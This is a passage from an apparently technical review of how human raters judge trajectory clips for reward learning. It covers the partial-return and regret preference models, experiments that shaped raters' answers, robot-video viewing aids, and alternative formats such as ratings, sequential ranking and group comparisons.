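Kaufmann and colleagues came closest to testing the idea on trajectories. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts each rater's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. Comparing response times only within each rater avoids mistaking a slow rater for a hard pair. On synthetic data with simulated times, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

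Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on text comparisons from 227 crowd workers, but real response times did not help. The workers had also given reasons and detailed ratings, which may have hidden the time they spent choosing. Agreement among the four raters of each pair was a better signal of preference strength, and the reward model that used it scored 3 points higher than the ordinary one on a separate benchmark.

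The trajectory test covered three simulated robots and a driving task, with 5,000 synthetic comparisons for each. It ranked the comparisons by the true difference in reward rather than by response time, so it does not show whether a rater's hesitation over two clips would help. Even with this ideal signal, the improvements were often within the margin of error.

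## What raters judge in a three-step clip, and how the question changes it

Two clips can earn the same reward and still be easy to tell apart. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. Two clips of two moves each both have a partial return of −2, so a rater who only adds up the rewards has to call a tie. But in one clip both moves are the best available, and in the other neither is. Most people would probably prefer the first.

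Regret captures this difference. When the result of every move is certain, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{partial return}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent could still collect from state $s$. Suppose both agents start 5 moves from the goal, so the best possible total is −5. The agent that walks towards the goal ends 3 moves away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The agent that walks away from the goal ends 7 moves from it, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead of summed reward, a rater prefers the first clip 98% of the time. With partial return, the formula gives 50%.

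Whether a rater has made a mistake therefore depends on which rule is used to check the answer. For this pair, "tie" is right under partial return but wrong under regret. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has lost no points yet, while another escapes a crash but loses points for a scrape. A rater who prefers the second car is wrong under partial return and right under regret.

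### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both rules on people, using a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the run. Any other move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds $1, and a roadblock takes away another $1.

The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned the rewards by driving the van on practice maps, then drove it twice on the map used in the study. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Although bad driving is easy to spot in this game, the best route is hard to find, which makes it a demanding test of the regret model, since that model depends on raters recognising the best moves.

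The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring too low on a quiz about the game. They excluded another 35, about two in five of those who had passed, for at least once preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers on 1,245 different pairs. These answers don't measure how often people err on the most obvious pairs, because the researchers had removed everyone who made that kind of error.

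Some pairs received more than one answer, so readers could calculate inter-rater agreement from the published data, but the paper does not report it. Knox and colleagues also dropped the "can't tell" answers without counting them, and did not report how often raters chose "same" or how long each comparison took. The pay can't be used to estimate that time, because $5 a session does not match the total of $2,145 for 143 people.

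### Which rule fits the answers

To compare the rules, Knox and colleagues gave each one the true rewards, fitted only their scale, and calculated the average cross-entropy loss on answers left out of the fitting. The last column in the table shows each loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the rule assigned to the rater's actual answer.

| Rule | Loss | Probability of the actual answer |
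|---|---|---|
| Every choice is 50-50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Parts of regret, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well, partly because each tie adds at least 0.69 to the loss under any of these rules. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret rank the clips in opposite orders, so regret's advantage would probably be smaller on pairs drawn at random.

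A separate test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues also allowed for a constant share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, but fitted the share to the data instead of assuming 10%. This did not improve the loss of any rule. However, the filter had already removed the people most likely to answer at random, so answers from a crowd without such checks might still need the correction.

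The choice of rule had a large effect on learning. From the first 1,437 answers, a reward model based on regret produced a nearly perfect driver, scoring 0.999 where 1 is the best possible and 0 is random driving. A model based on partial return scored −12.7. It did badly because adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two three-move clips has the higher total. Adding $2 per move, for example, raises both totals by $6. But a move that cost $1 then earns $1, so the van earns the most by never reaching its destination.

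The researchers fixed this by collecting more pairs, including some in which a clip ended early. With all 1,812 answers, both rules led to near-optimal driving, but with small subsets the regret rule did so more often.

### Clips that start in the same place

If both clips start from the same state, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ cancels out, so the rater only has to compare what each agent collected and where it ended up. If the clips start in different states, the rater also has to judge how good each starting position was and allow for it.

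Raters seem to correct for the starting position only about half as much as regret requires. The fitted rule in the table puts separate weights on the partial return, the value of the end state and the value of the start state. Under regret, the three weights would be equal in size, with the start state's negative. The fitted weights were 1, 0.94 and −0.53.

A small correction can change which agent a rater prefers. In the earlier task, where each move loses 1 point, suppose that agent A starts 10 moves from the goal and takes two steps towards it, while agent B starts 4 moves away, steps back and then returns. A has a regret of 0 and B a regret of 2, so A made the better decisions. With the fitted weights, however, A scores −4.2 and B −3.6, so a rater who judged this way would prefer B, which made no net progress but was closer to the goal throughout.

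This error could not have occurred if the two agents had started in the same place. Raters' answers should therefore match regret more closely when both clips start from the same state, but making such pairs requires a simulator that can return the agent to a chosen state.

### Showing, training and asking

Knox and colleagues suspected that training and the wording of the question could influence which rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They displayed the relevant quantity beside each clip, trained raters to use it, or changed only the question. The version they published in 2026 adds two follow-up experiments. In one, raters trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game.

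The table shows how often answers matched an error-free version of the rule the researchers were encouraging. Each control group saw the same kind of clips without the encouragement.

| What changed | Rule encouraged | Raters (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 64 / 50 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 65 / 50 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
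| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The error rate measured in the control groups depends on the reference used to score their answers. In the training experiment, the same control-group answers would count as 46% wrong under partial return but 31% wrong under regret. The paper does not explain how these percentages treat ties, which are probably common when most moves cost $1, so the true error rates may be lower.

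Control raters matched regret less often in the display experiment (55.9%) than in the others (about 69% to 73%). This fits the explanation above, because most clips in the display experiment started in different places, while the other experiments used same-start pairs. But the display experiment also used a different recruitment site, a different question ("Which shows better behavior?") and more pairs chosen so that the rules would disagree, and any of these could account for the gap.

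Raters in the display experiment saw either each clip's partial return or its regret, with no instruction to use it. Matches with that quantity rose by 20 to 27 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from the choice of pairs. The second of two rounds used pairs in which one van finished its run early, and these may have been easier to judge. They accounted for more than 40% of the answers from raters who saw a figure, compared with 21% in the control group. The method also needs a known reward function, so it can't help a project that is using raters to find one.

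In the training experiment, raters learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two clips the same way as regret when both start in the same place. They practised on 18 pairs, the last 12 with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs on a new map. The question also named the quantity they had learned. Training raised the rate at which raters' choices matched partial return by 22 points, but the rate for regret by only 7, because untrained raters' choices were already closer to regret.

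Training also made raters less likely to choose "can't tell". They chose it for 0.6% of pairs after learning partial return and 1.8% after learning regret, compared with 5.4% in the control group. In the question experiment, the rates were 2.9% for the partial-return question, 1.8% for the regret question and 3.6% for the neutral question, which served as the control. Both control groups followed the same procedure, so the difference between 5.4% and 3.6% roughly indicates how much these rates vary with nine or ten raters. The researchers do not report how often people chose "same".

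Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set pay at $15 an hour, based on the median time in a pilot study. They paid $7.50 for the training experiment and $3.75 for the question experiment, which had no lessons on a rule. Those payments imply sessions of about 30 and 15 minutes. The shorter session included learning the game and a survey, so the 50 comparisons took at most 18 seconds each on average. The lessons added about 15 minutes per person, which is another 18 seconds per comparison for a rater who judges 50 pairs but less than a second for one who judges 1,000.

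When raters agreed more closely with a rule, the resulting agent was not always better. After raters were trained to judge by partial return, a reward model based on partial return often failed to learn good driving. Too few of the randomly generated clips ended early, so the blind spot described above returned. Results improved when the researchers added 50 synthetic answers about such clips.

A real project could not train raters on the task they will judge, because nobody yet knows the right answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the delivery game, then had them judge a space game with a different look and different rewards. Partial-return training carried over to the space game, but regret training did not change the match.

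The researchers blame fatigue from learning a difficult rule and then a second game, but their survey only partly supports this. On a seven-point scale from "very easy" to "very difficult", raters trained on regret scored the effort of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return, but 2.4 is still close to "very easy". Raters also scored their own skill at finding the quantity at 4.6 out of 7 for regret and 6.0 for partial return, so the calculation itself may have been the main obstacle. Adding up three rewards works the same way in any game, while finding the best possible final score requires planning a route through an unfamiliar map. Another possible reason is that untrained raters already matched regret on 73% of pairs, which left less room for improvement.

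The control group in the question experiment read "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The partial-return question raised the match with partial return by 10 points, while the regret question had no significant effect. The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves, so other phrasings might work better.

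With nine raters per group, even the 10-point rise is uncertain. If two of the nine had followed partial return perfectly and the rest had answered like the control group, the match would have reached about 65%. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the result, because they treat answers as independent even though each person gave about 50. The training experiments have the same problem, but most of their effects were larger.

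A follow-up with ten raters per group added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so a bad decision could have a good result. A van close to its destination should avoid a tunnel, but if it enters one, it may come out even closer. Under the regret rule, entering counts as a mistake wherever the van comes out. A different rule, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call change in expected return, measures how much the van's prospects actually improved.

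The question about decision-making again did not move answers significantly towards regret. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was intended to favour the actual result. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it did move answers significantly closer to regret. Wording can therefore have unintended effects, though with so few people this one may be due to chance.

### Measuring preferences or shaping them

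Teaching people which clip to prefer seems to defeat the purpose of asking them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into an answer, not the values themselves. That is easy to accept in the delivery game, where every rater learned the same dollar amounts and the training did not alter them. In a real project the rater's values are unknown, so nobody can check whether the training has changed them.

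The survey suggests that how far raters agreed with the rule they were taught depends on the rule. Raters trained on regret mostly agreed with it, averaging 6.3 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Those trained on partial return averaged only 4.2, yet they followed the rule much more often than untrained raters did, so some of their answers probably reflected the instruction rather than what they would have chosen themselves.

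The training may also have simply taught people the game better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that all raters had passed a comprehension test, and that if one group had understood the rewards better, its answers should have fit both rules better than the other groups' answers did. No group's answers did so. This argument works well for partial-return training, which moved answers away from regret.

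It works less well for regret training, which moved answers closer to both rules than the control group's answers were. The researchers excluded only 1 of 11 people from the regret group for failing the checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The regret lessons may therefore have improved people's understanding of the game as well as changing the rule they used.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people giving feedback often answer without holding a real opinion, form preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, and read the same question in different ways. If so, even a neutral question does not reveal a preference the rater already held. A rater asked "Which path do you prefer?" still has to decide whether to judge the money earned so far or the van's prospects, and two raters may decide differently.

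Earlier projects also steered their raters. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only events they had seen in the clip, which is close to asking for partial return. Such instructions are reasonable when a project has already decided what the agent should do and needs people to recognise it, but they are harder to defend when it aims to learn what the raters themselves want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect separate answers under different rules. Winning a lottery is better than losing one, but buying the ticket may be a poor decision. A reward model could learn from both judgements. Asking both questions about every pair would take more rater time, and nobody has yet measured whether the second answer justifies it.

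## Robot-arm videos with and without viewing aids

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed raters' answers by showing a number beside each clip. *FARPLS* shows raters pictures of key moments, charts, and reminders to stay attentive. These aids are meant to help people compare whole runs of a robot arm, which contain more detail than a 1.5-second clip. *FARPLS* also measured both rater time and self-consistency, which few studies of trajectory videos do.

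### What the first twelve raters missed

The researchers began with a small study of where raters struggle. Twelve people, most of them new to robotics, watched a simulated arm pick up one of six cans and put it in a bin. Each compared 36 pairs of videos on a plain display modelled on the one from 2017. This took 6 to 22 minutes, with an average of 15.4, or about 26 seconds a pair. Participants then watched a recording of their own session and explained their choices.

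All the participants put either safety or efficiency first, but many had trouble turning that priority into a rule. One participant treated knocking over a can as a serious fault because he thought the robot would then be unable to pick it up. He later saw the robot push a can over and grasp it anyway, so he changed the weight he gave to collisions. A rater who revises a rule partway through may contradict an earlier answer without being careless. Other participants could not tell whether the arm had taken a long path because they did not know what length was normal.

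Participants also overlooked details. One missed a slight collision between the can and the table, and nobody could see contact force or power use in a video. Participants had trouble staying attentive because every pair showed the same simple task. One called the work "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

### Keyframes, charts and reminders

The researchers designed four aids to address these problems. The first was a set of buttons for keyframes, the moments when the arm hit something, picked up the can, lifted it highest or let it go. Clicking a button replayed that moment in a loop, in both videos if both contained it.

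Charts showed how unusual a run was. For each feature, such as path length or contact force, the software calculated

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the value for this run, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all runs. It then charted the feature with the largest $z$, ignoring the sign. Suppose the average path is 1.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and this arm travelled 1.7 metres. Path length then has a $z$ of 2.5, and the rater sees a chart of it unless another feature is even further from normal. The chart also marks the value for the other run in the pair.

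The software also chose the order of the pairs. It grouped similar runs and started with pairs from groups the rater had not yet seen, so that raters would learn the range of behaviour early.

The last aid was feedback on consistency. After the first 15 pairs, and after every 10 more, the software repeated a randomly chosen earlier pair. Raters who gave the same answer again saw a message praising their care, while those who changed their answer saw one asking if they were tired and reminding them to stay attentive.

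For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 42 new participants and randomly split them into two groups of 21. Each participant judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Both groups had side-by-side videos and a progress bar, but only one had the four viewing aids. The pairs came from 30 runs, which can form 435 pairs, so each pair received about five answers per group. This is enough to calculate inter-rater agreement, but the researchers do not report it.

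### Ten points more consistent, 39% slower

| Measure | Plain display | With aids | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | 0.002 |
| Time per pair, counting all 115 | 11.7 s | 16.3 s | |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |

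The times exclude loading. They probably include the repeats, because the researchers describe them as the time spent on all the videos. If they covered only the 105 different pairs, the averages would be 12.9 and 17.9 seconds, and the aided group would still have taken 39% longer.

The gain in self-consistency of ten percentage points amounts to about 21 answers, since each group answered 210 repeats. Given the spread between participants, the true gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The extra time could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 14 minutes per person.

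The aids did not significantly change mental load, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group of 21. The data are compatible with an increase in mental load of up to about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. The result for boredom is also weak, because its p-value comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test.

Time per pair fell during the session in both groups, more steeply with the aids. The researchers conclude that the aided group learned faster, but that group also had more to learn because the buttons and charts were new to them. The aided group's times rose slightly near the end, possibly because the later pairs were harder, so its curve mixes the effects of practice and pair order. The plain group saw its pairs in random order, which makes its curve a better measure of practice. Some of that group's speedup may still have come from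 boredom, and the researchers do not report whether people remained as self-consistent as they sped up.

The plain display took 26 seconds a pair in the first stage but only 12 in the second, and practice alone can't explain the difference. If second-stage raters had also taken 26 seconds on each of their first 36 pairs, they would have had to average just over 5 seconds on the rest, and the longest videos ran for 8 seconds. The first-stage figure may include loading time, and first-stage raters knew less about what to expect from a long session.

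### What raised self-consistency

Because the aided group received all four aids together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Stanovcic, Sliwowski and Lee (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested charts separately on a different task. Twelve people, each using one of four displays, marked when a robot's actions, such as grasping and lifting, began and ended in assembly videos. Those with video alone took 11.0 seconds per action and matched expert labels for 97.0% of the running time. Those who also had charts of force and gripper width took 18.5 seconds and matched for 99.4%. Charts can therefore make labelling more accurate but considerably slower. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to choosing the better of two successful runs, because that choice is partly a matter of opinion, whereas the start of a grasp has a correct answer that a force reading can reveal.

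The feedback messages are a bigger problem for interpreting the result, because they were about self-consistency, which is what the researchers measured. A participant who noticed that pairs were repeated could try to remember earlier answers, which would raise self-consistency without improving judgement. Repeats came on average about 30 pairs, or 6 to 8 minutes of labelling, after the first showing. The first repeat avoids this problem because it came before any message, but it provides only 21 answers per group.

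The order of the pairs may also have made the test easier for the aided group. The software drew each repeat from all the pairs judged so far, so early pairs had more chances to come back. On average, about 3.5 of the 10 repeats came from the first 15 pairs, which made up only a seventh of the total. In the aided group, the earliest pairs showed contrasting runs, which are probably easier to judge consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports such a pattern for written answers, with people choosing the same side again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of cases where they had called it "slightly better".

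Raters can answer consistently and still be wrong. A rater who always followed the chart could score 100% for consistency on repeated comparisons, even if the charted feature mattered little to the task. The software picked statistically unusual features, but an unusual path length, for example, does not necessarily make the robot's behaviour better or worse.

Participants used the added information. One said he would compare power use when he could not choose between two runs on collisions and smoothness. In the plain group, 18 of 21 people had not considered power use and 14 had not considered contact force. The researchers count these as overlooked features, but nobody can see them in a plain video. Showing them to only one group meant that the two groups judged from different information.

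Changing the display may also change people's preferences. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people the same pairs of robot paths in virtual reality and in two kinds of video. The participants' answers matched across displays only 67% to 69% of the time. The researchers did not repeat pairs within a display, so some of the mismatch may be because people answer inconsistently even when the display stays the same.

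The best test of the viewing aids would be whether a robot learns better from answers raters gave while using them. *FARPLS* did not train a reward model, because it considered its set of answers too small.

### More time per pair or more pairs

Suppose the whole gain in self-consistency is real. A project could pay for it with 39% more time per pair, or use the same time to collect 39% more answers on the plain display. To compare these options, assume that each rater has a settled preference for every pair and departs from it at random with probability $e$. With two possible answers, self-consistency $c$ is then

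$$c=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

The last row of the table applies the information-theory calculation used earlier for noisy answers.

| | Plain display | With aids |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 79% | 89% |
| Implied error rate | 12% | 6% |
| Answers in an hour | 307 | 221 |
| Equivalent perfect answers | 145 | 150 |

The two options are almost equal by this calculation. If the aids raised self-consistency only to 84%, an hour of rating with them would be worth about 126 perfect answers, less than an hour with the plain display. But if every pair took another 10 seconds to load, the aids would add only 21% to the time per pair, and an hour with them would be worth about 19% more than an hour without. The calculation ignores ties and treats every departure from a rater's usual preference as an error, so it cannot show whether that preference was well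 informed.

Aids look better when a project needs a reliable answer for each pair, as in a small test set. Three people using the plain display would take 35 seconds in total, and their majority vote would be wrong about 4% of the time if they shared the same preferences and made independent errors. One person with the aids would be wrong 6% of the time but take only 16 seconds. But the aids take work to set up, because someone must choose the features and write software to extract them. This is easier in a simulator, which records every contact and position, than with a real robot.

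Extra plain comparisons may also add little. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained real robots on four tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table. When raters gave one overall preference for each pair of videos, the robots succeeded 33% of the time on average. Collecting roughly three to six times as many of these preferences raised the figure only to 34%. When raters instead compared each pair on several named criteria, such as speed and carefulness, success rose to 75%. Those robots also learned from a separate score for each criterion, so the improvement did not come from the questions alone.

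### Why a pair took 12 seconds

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. Raters using the plain display in *FARPLS* took about 8 seconds longer, even excluding loading time.

Clip length probably accounts for a large part of the difference. The can videos showed whole runs of up to 8 seconds, and raters could play both at once. Watching two 8-second videos together would take 6.5 seconds longer than watching 1.5-second clips, which is most of the gap. However, the researchers give only the maximum length. If a typical run lasted 5 seconds, watching both videos together once would account for 3.5 of the extra seconds and leave 4.5 for replays and thought. Raters could also play the videos one at a time, which would double the viewing time.

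The task also gave raters more to check. Every run in the main experiment was successful, so raters had to compare how the robots did the job, including collisions, smoothness and the position of the gripper on the can. In 2017, by contrast, many early clips showed a robot that had fallen over beside one that had not, a difference raters can see almost at once.

Raters of the can videos also had to decide for themselves what mattered, whereas Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, for example, to put standing upright before speed. Without such a ranking, a rater comparing a fast arm that bumps a can with a slow one that doesn't has to decide which matters more before answering. Torne and colleagues describe a similar problem in a task where a robot puts toast on a plate. One robot picked up the toast with its gripper, which was unhygienic, while another used the spatula but dropped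 the toast.

In their timing data, raters who gave one overall preference took 1.85 times as long per answer as those who answered on several criteria, because the second group watched the videos once for all their answers. In the toast task, raters answering on several criteria gave about five answers per pair. If the same saving applied there, and each answer took equally long after viewing, watching the videos would account for about 57% of the time for a single comparison. Deciding on an overall preference may well take longer than deciding on speed alone, which would make that share smaller.

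Ding and colleagues reported 10 to 20 seconds for whole trajectories of robot hands, so 12 seconds is not unusual for videos of this kind. Their raters also answered a loosely defined question about which hand moved more like a human's, so that study can't separate the causes either. A direct test would show the same can videos to two groups and give only one group a fixed ranking of criteria, such as fewer collisions first and then less time. The difference in rating time between the groups would measure how much time the open question adds.

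## Side-by-side clips against ratings, sequences and groups

Timings from Torne and colleagues suggest that raters may spend more than half of each comparison just watching. A project can therefore save time by getting more information from each clip. Raters can score clips one at a time, compare each new clip with one they already know, or judge whole groups, instead of choosing between two new clips each time.

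### Pairs and ratings of the same gestures

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) compared pairwise choices with ratings, using short videos of animated figures that gesture as they talk. Judging these videos resembles judging how naturally a robot moves, though no agent was learning a task. Each of the 100 participants judged ten pairs of videos in both formats, some starting with pairs and others with ratings. In the pair format, they watched two videos side by side and chose the one with the more human-like movements, or "equal". In the rating format, they watched the two videos one at a time and scored each from 1 to 5.

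| Measure | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Time per page of two videos | 25 s | 31 s |
| Reliability of 12 people's average (intraclass correlation) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between single people (weighted kappa) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Participants who preferred the format | 56% | 44% |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in the averaged answers that comes from the videos rather than the raters. Like Fleiss' kappa, weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

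The difference in reliability matters more than the six seconds. If one person's answers have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ people has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Ratings from 12 people have a reliability of 0.62, so $r$ is about 0.12 and reaching 0.77 would take about 25 people. Twelve people spend a total of 5 minutes judging a pair, while 25 people spend about 13 minutes rating the same two videos.

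Part of this gap arises because some raters are stricter than others. If one person gives every video a 4 and another gives every video a 3, they disagree on the scores but not on which video is better. Asking them to choose between two videos removes that difference. Adjusting each person's scores for strictness would also help, and Wolfert and colleagues recommend showing raters a poor and an excellent example before they start.

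The time saving may come mostly from the design of the pages rather than from comparing pairs. Only the pair display let people play both videos at once, which saves 6 seconds with two 6-second videos. The rating page also asked for two answers instead of one.

The preference for pairs was not statistically significant. People who started with ratings did prefer pairs, but those who started with pairs showed no clear preference. The two formats produced similar rankings of the videos, with a Kendall's tau of 0.46.

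### Ratings of agent behaviour

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people scored one segment of agent behaviour at a time and found this less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing pairs. Ratings also let a rater say that two clips are both bad, which isn't possible when the only choices are "left", "right" and "tie".

To learn from ratings, the reward model needs a rule that links rewards to scores. White and colleagues scale each segment's predicted total reward to a value $R$ between 0 and 1 and divide that range into classes, such as "bad" and "good". If class $i$ runs from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, the model predicts that the rater will choose it with probability

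$$Q_i=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

where a larger $k$ means a more consistent rater. With four equal classes, $k$ = 10 and $R$ = 0.6, the model gives "good" (0.5 to 0.75) a 46% chance, "bad" 28%, "very good" 22% and "very bad" 5%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded ratings more probable.

The method sets the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the rater assigned to it. A strict rater who calls most segments bad therefore gets a wide "bad" class. This works for one rater, but if a project pools ratings from a strict rater and a lenient one, a single set of boundaries can't fit both.

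In tests with synthetic raters, ratings could beat the same number of pairwise comparisons, even though each rating covers only one segment instead of two. Five or six rating classes beat comparisons for a two-legged walker. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes did, but using more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the results worsened because they gave the synthetic rater evenly spaced class boundaries.

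Human ratings follow the reference reward less closely than synthetic ratings do. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories of a robot arm and a one-legged hopping robot. They frequently gave different ratings to trajectories with similar total rewards, which a synthetic rater would have rated alike. Agents trained on the synthetic ratings did slightly better than those trained on the human ratings. The paper attributes this to human noise, but some of the differences in the ratings may reflect qualities that the reward function leaves out.

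Ratings can be very consistent when the question is precise. In *StrideWorld*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested programs that generate video of a scene as a user moves the camera. Ten paid assistants judged whether the camera in each of 160 videos moved steadily and followed the commands. The instructions defined "good" in detail, including no stalls, jumps or sudden changes of speed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87, and raters gave the same answer in 81 of 82 repeat judgements. The gesture study, with a kappa of 0.14, used a different form of the statistic and five possible scores, but the question probably explains much of the gap, because "How human-like was the agent?" depends far more on opinion.

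### One new clip per question

A rater who compares ten separate pairs has to watch 20 clips. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hwang, Lee and colleagues reduce this to 11 with SeqRank, which pairs each new clip with one the rater has already seen. One version uses the previous clip, and the other uses the best clip so far. Akrour and colleagues had already used the best-so-far rule in 2012, with a program in place of a human expert.

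SeqRank also adds pairs that nobody compared. A rater who prefers B to A and C to B should prefer C to A, so the program records that preference without another comparison. If a rater sees four clips and prefers each new one to the last, three answers put all four in order, which gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. If the new clips are alternately better and worse than the one before, three answers give only three pairs.

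With the best-so-far rule, the $n$th clip has a 1 in $n$ chance of being the best yet, if clips arrive in random order. When it is, one answer places it above all $n-1$ earlier clips. Otherwise the answer only places it below the current best. The average number of pairs per answer is therefore

$$\frac1n(n-1)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\cdot 1=2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)$$

which approaches 2 as the sequence grows.

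| Ten answers about | Clips to watch | Pairs on average | Pairs at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Each new clip and the previous one | 11 | About 14 | 55 |
| Each new clip and the best so far | 11 | About 16 | 55 |

The added pairs are less useful than new answers. A reward model gives each segment one total, so if it scores C above B and B above A, it already scores C above A. Adding that pair gives the ordering more weight in training but provides no new information.

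Answers under the best-so-far rule also become more predictable as the sequence goes on. The eleventh clip, for example, beats the best of the previous ten only one time in eleven. Measured by Shannon entropy, the first ten answers carry as much information as 6.6 answers about evenly matched pairs.

One mistake can also produce several wrong pairs. Suppose an eleventh clip is worse than six of the earlier ten and better than the other four, and the rater compares it with the best of the ten. A correct answer adds one pair. If the rater presses the wrong key, the program places the new clip above all ten, which adds ten pairs, six of them wrong.

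Hwang and colleagues ran their simulated tests with an error-free synthetic rater, so they did not face this problem. For the same number of answers, the best-so-far rule raised the average reward by 29% on five movement tasks and the average success rate by 25% on six robot-arm tasks. When a real arm had to place a block, it succeeded 34% of the time with separate pairs and 51% with the best-so-far rule.

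Thirty-five people also tested the methods on a running robot. Five of them trained agents from scratch with 200 answers. Compared with separate pairs, the best-so-far rule gave results 48% better, and comparing with the previous clip gave results 39% better. The other 30 people gave 20 answers to adjust agents that had already learned from synthetic answers. Five people are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but their results suggest that human errors do not cancel it.

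Participants preferred the new formats, rating separate pairs 2.20 on a five-point satisfaction scale, comparison with the previous clip 3.00 and comparison with the best so far 3.93. They said it was convenient to compare a new clip with their favourite, perhaps because they already knew the favourite. Comparing with a favourite may also save time if raters watch clips in turn and can skip the familiar one. If both clips play together, raters still have to watch a full clip for each question.

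### Choosing between groups

One answer can also cover many clips. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues built software for this in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It arranges recorded behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones on the same branch. A user picks two branches, watches the two groups of videos, moves or removes any that do not belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Users can see what they have already compared and decide what to compare next, whereas standard comparison software chooses the pairs for them.

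Experts using this display recorded 86.7% more preferences in the same working time than with ordinary pairs, which works out to 46% less time per preference. Kompatscher and colleagues also report lower error rates. In simulations on six robot tasks, agents trained with group comparisons earned 69% more reward.

However, a preference inferred from a group answer, unlike a separate judgement, can be wrong even when the rater answers correctly. An earlier tool, CLRVis, turned a choice between groups of $m$ and $n$ items into $m\times n$ pairs, so one answer about groups of four and five clips would yield 20 pairs. Suppose the clips in the preferred group deserve scores of 9, 8, 7 and 3, and those in the other group deserve 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The rater is right to prefer the first group, but 3 of the 20 pairs are wrong, because the clip that deserves a 3 is worse than three clips in the other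 group.

Kompatscher and colleagues build their training data differently, but any method that extracts pairs from an answer about two groups has to deal with such overlap. Grouping similar behaviours reduces the overlap but also makes the pairs more alike, so 20 pairs may give the reward model little more information than one typical pair from the same two groups.

### Playing clips together or in turn

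When two clips play together, a rater can look closely at only one at a time and may miss a brief stumble in the other. When they play in turn, the rater can watch each one fully but has to remember the first while watching the second, and viewing takes twice as long.

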